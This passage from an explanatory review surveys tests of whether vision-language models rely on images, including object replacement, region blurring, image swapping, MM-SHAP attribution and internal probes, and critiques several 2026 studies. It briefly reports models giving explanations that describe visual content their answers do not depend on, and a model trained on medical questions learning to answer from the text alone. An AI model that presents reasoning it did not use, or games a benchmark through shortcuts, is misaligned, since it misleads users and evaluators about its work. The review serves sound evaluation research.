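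Replacing the object is a better test, because the correct answer is now "no". The models still answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions. Judging by their ordinary POPE scores, they wrongly answer "yes" to at most about 10% of questions about objects absent from unedited photographs. They were wrong much more often on the edited photographs, most likely because the rest of the scene still suggested the object. Some errors may come from the editing, for example if the image generator left part of the object or another one like it in the picture.

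These models were using the image. Lan and colleagues also measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no". Replacing the object lowered this margin, but it stayed higher than it was with no image. The models were evidently using the scene, such as a baseball field, to judge whether it contained a glove. The ratio can't show this, because removing the image removes both the field and the glove.

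### Blurring the relevant region

Zhang (2026) reports in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* that blurring the relevant part of the image left the output nearly unchanged on 40–97% of questions. The range covers six open models on POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench.

Zhang's procedure takes the main noun phrase from the question, uses an object detector to find the matching region, and blurs it. If the detector finds nothing with enough confidence, the program blurs the whole image. The Visual Sensitivity Index then compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token before and after the blur. With P for the probabilities with the clear image and Q for those with the blurred one:

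sensitivity = sum of P × log(P / Q) over all tokens

The result is zero if the probabilities don't change. Zhang counts a question as insensitive if the result is below 0.05. With natural logarithms, a fall in the model's probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% gives about 0.05, so a question can count as insensitive even if the output changes a little.

The 97% figure is not the share of answers that ignore the image. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of questions were insensitive when Zhang blurred the relevant region, but only 6% were when the blur covered the whole image. The highest shares also tended to come from HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams, and Zhang acknowledges that blurring one region works poorly on these.

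Many insensitive answers may also be right to stay the same, since a model could still recognise a blurred refrigerator from its size, shape, colour and the kitchen around it. Covering parts of the region instead of blurring it gave almost the same share of insensitive answers for Qwen3-VL-8B (42.0%), so detail that survives the blur is probably not the whole explanation, but the surroundings may still reveal the object. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of questions in the least sensitive fifth and on none in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

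Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to the way developers train vision encoders. The correlation would also appear if some questions were easy to answer after the blur.

Zhang's main evidence of a failure inside the models comes from 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of the six models, a classifier trained on the vision encoder's output told blurred images from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the model's most probable answer changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model doesn't carry it through to the answer.

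This comparison is weaker than it looks because the classifier and the model had different tasks. The classifier had to detect blur, for which guessing would score 50%. The model had to answer a question about the picture, and its answer should not have changed if the blurred object was still recognisable. A better test would use a classifier that answers the same question from the blurred image, so that the evaluator knows whether the model's answer should have changed.

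### Swapping whole images

The easiest test is to pair each question with the image from another question and count how many answers change. It requires no image editing, and the model receives an ordinary picture. The Perceptual Score also shuffles images, but it measures the loss of accuracy rather than the number of changed answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) used this test to study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one that other researchers had trained on medical questions without images, and one trained on medical questions with images. The table shows the results averaged over four medical benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. The ratio is accuracy with a grey canvas divided by accuracy with the right image.

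| Version | Right image | Grey canvas | Shuffled image | Ratio | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 0.77 | 48.2% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 0.80 | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 0.79 | 39.8% |

The version trained with images was the most accurate, but shuffling changed fewer of its answers than the original's. The generalisation ratio was nearly the same for all three versions, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed this difference.

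Zafar and colleagues conclude that about 60% of this version's answers "ignore image content entirely". That goes too far, because the new image will often support the same answer as the old one. If the question is whether the liver is normal and most of the scans show normal livers, "yes" will usually be right for both. With p for the share of images that support "yes", a model that reads every image perfectly will change its answer this often:

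expected share of changed answers = 2p(1 − p)

When the images in a yes/no benchmark are swapped at random, even a model with perfect vision would change at most 50% of its answers on average, and only 32% if four fifths of the images support "yes". Zafar and colleagues treat any rate below 50% as low.

A model can change fewer answers when images are shuffled and yet use the images better. On 100 questions from VQA-RAD, shuffling changed 43 of the original version's answers and 29 of those from the version trained with images. But the accuracy advantage of the right image over a shuffled one rose from 9 to 17 percentage points with training. At least 17 of the trained version's 29 changes were therefore from a right answer to a wrong one. The original version's 43 changes lost it only 9 correct answers overall, so many of them had no effect on its score or improved it. The sample is small,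 so these figures are uncertain, but they don't support the view that training made the model ignore the images.

The evidence of a shortcut is much stronger on PMC-VQA. Training with images, on questions from the same source, raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 29% to 48% with a grey canvas. The model had evidently learnt to answer many more of the questions from the text. The ratio also reflects the problem in this case, rising from 0.58 to 0.84.

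The most surprising result is for PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, where the version trained without images scored 65% with shuffled images and 56% with the right ones. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so this could be chance.

Zafar and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations described something in the image. Between 68% and 74% of responses did, and 38–43% of all responses described something visual but gave an answer that did not change after shuffling. They call this hallucinated visual reasoning, although the label also covers answers that were correct for both images. A plain-language account of the study, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, gives a clearer example. The researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The version trained without images flagged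 the chest X-ray as unsuitable but still described a normal liver. The version trained with images declined to answer.

That refusal was the right response, but it also shows a problem with random swaps. A model can detect the wrong kind of scan and change its answer without being able to tell a healthy liver from a diseased one.

#### Similar images

Evaluators can make the swap harder to notice by choosing a similar image. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that check their own answers to medical questions. A model first proposed an answer, then judged in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. If it accepted the answer, the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one from the same dataset, nearly always one paired with the same type of question, and asked the model to judge the answer again.

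After the image changed, the models still accepted 970 of 1,218 correct answers (79.6%) and 784 of 1,055 wrong ones (74.3%). These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower figures, 70.4% and 66.4%, but most judgements stayed the same in both cases.

Jin and colleagues "do not interpret this result as evidence that the verifier ignores the image". The most similar chest X-ray may also show an enlarged heart, in which case the model should accept the same answer. They conclude only that the models' judgements depended on the image to some extent, but that this dependence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

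They also directed the models to the relevant part of the image, which people had marked. Outlining this region improved the separation by 1.3 percentage points and cropping to it reduced the separation by 10.1 points, but both intervals include zero. Models can misjudge the relevant evidence even when it is in view.

A random replacement image may be so different that the model reacts to the mismatch, while a similar one may leave the correct answer unchanged. Recording the correct answer for each new image solves this by turning the swap into a counterfactual pair. Ye and colleagues also include pairs in which the image changes but the answer should not. A model does well on both kinds of pair only if it responds to the relevant fact and ignores the rest.

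### Dividing the credit between image and text

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed MM-SHAP for models that take images and text. It builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together.

The players here are the words of the text and the patches of the image. The program hides different combinations of them and records how the model's output changes when it restores each one. A word or patch's Shapley value is its average effect over these combinations. MM-SHAP adds up the sizes of the effects, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and calculates the share that comes from the image:

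image share = image effects / (image effects + text effects)

Unlike the ratio, the image share doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A model that uses every image but misreads most of them can have a high image share and low accuracy.

But MM-SHAP also hides parts of the input, so it can't fully solve the problem of the stop sign. Suppose the image and a clue in the text are each enough to answer the question. Restoring either one helps only when the other is hidden. MM-SHAP averages over both orders of restoring them, so each gets half the credit, even if the model uses only the text when it has both. The method also needs many runs for each question, and images with missing patches look unlike those the model normally receives.

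### Measuring inside the model

A probe is a small classifier for reading a piece of information from a model's internal activations. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to study whether mirages also occur when the image is present. For example, a model might receive an X-ray but give the description it would have given without one.

Since nobody can observe this directly, the researchers labelled responses by comparing them with the model's responses to the same question without the image. They counted a response as mirage-like if the answers were the same and the wording was very similar, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. To keep the probe from just learning which topics produce mirages, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed although the image and the meaning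 stayed the same.

On VQA-RAD, probes trained on these cases predicted the label with 75% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that saw only the response text reached 62% and 59%. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the label beyond the wording.

Probes that used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image did much better, at 97% and 96%. Some of this accuracy comes from how the labels are defined, because they depend on how the model responds without the image, and a refusal is likely to produce different activations from an answer. A more basic problem with the labels is that a model may give nearly identical responses when it reads the stop sign in the photograph and when it recalls the rule without the photograph, which would count as mirage-like.

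Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two mechanisms:

- **Textual biases.** The model answers from the text alone and doesn't use visual representations.
- **Spurious images.** The text leads the model to represent visual content that isn't there, and it answers as if it had seen it.

Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. A language model classified 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The text of the VQA-RAD questions also lowered Ovis2.5-2B's average confidence in the correct answer, while the text from the other two benchmarks raised it. If the text helps so little on VQA-RAD, something else must produce the mirages there, and the researchers suggest an imagined image.

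The distinction would matter in practice, because removing textual clues from the questions would do little about imagined images. But the three benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the probes don't show an imagined image directly. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational.

#### Reading information and changing it

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers could often read the correct number of legs when the model gave the wrong one. Across twelve benchmarks, their classifiers could read the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. When the researchers exchanged internal states, only the late ones shifted the answer.

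Exchanging states is an intervention, so it gives better evidence about what the model uses than a probe does. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* also reports interventions, which cut off access to the image partway through a response. If the rest of the response changes, the model was still relying on that access. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the image, or the information it needed may already have been stored in the states that remain. Interventions can also put a model into an internal state that would never occur normally, much as a black rectangle creates an unnatural photograph.

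### Choosing between the tests

The tests differ in what an evaluator needs to run them and in how they can mislead.

| Test | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Does the answer follow the fact that changed? | Answers only | High to build, two runs per pair | Unnatural edits, or photographs that differ in other ways |
| Replacing or hiding an object | Does the answer depend on the object or on its surroundings? | Answers only | Moderate, with other models doing the editing | Traces of the object, or surroundings that still justify the answer |
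| Blurring a region | Do the output probabilities depend on detail in that region? | Output probabilities | Moderate, one extra run per question | Wrong region, or answers that are rightly unchanged |
| Swapping whole images | Does the answer depend on which image the model receives? | Answers only | Low, one extra run per question | Answers that are rightly unchanged, or reactions to an obvious mismatch |
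| MM-SHAP | What share of the influence on the output comes from the image? | Output probabilities | High, many runs per question | Unnatural partial inputs, and credit shared between redundant clues |
| Probes | What information do the activations contain? | Internal activations | Moderate, with labelled examples for training | Information that the model doesn't use |
| Internal interventions | Which internal states affect the answer? | Control of the model's internals | High, with specialist work for each model | Unnatural internal states |

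An evaluator testing a commercial model can often see only its answers, which rules out most of the tests in the lower half of the table. A practical approach is to start with swapped images, because they take little work to prepare, and then check a sample of the unchanged answers by hand. If most of those answers should have changed, the model has a problem. If not, the evaluator has learnt little and needs pairs with known answers.
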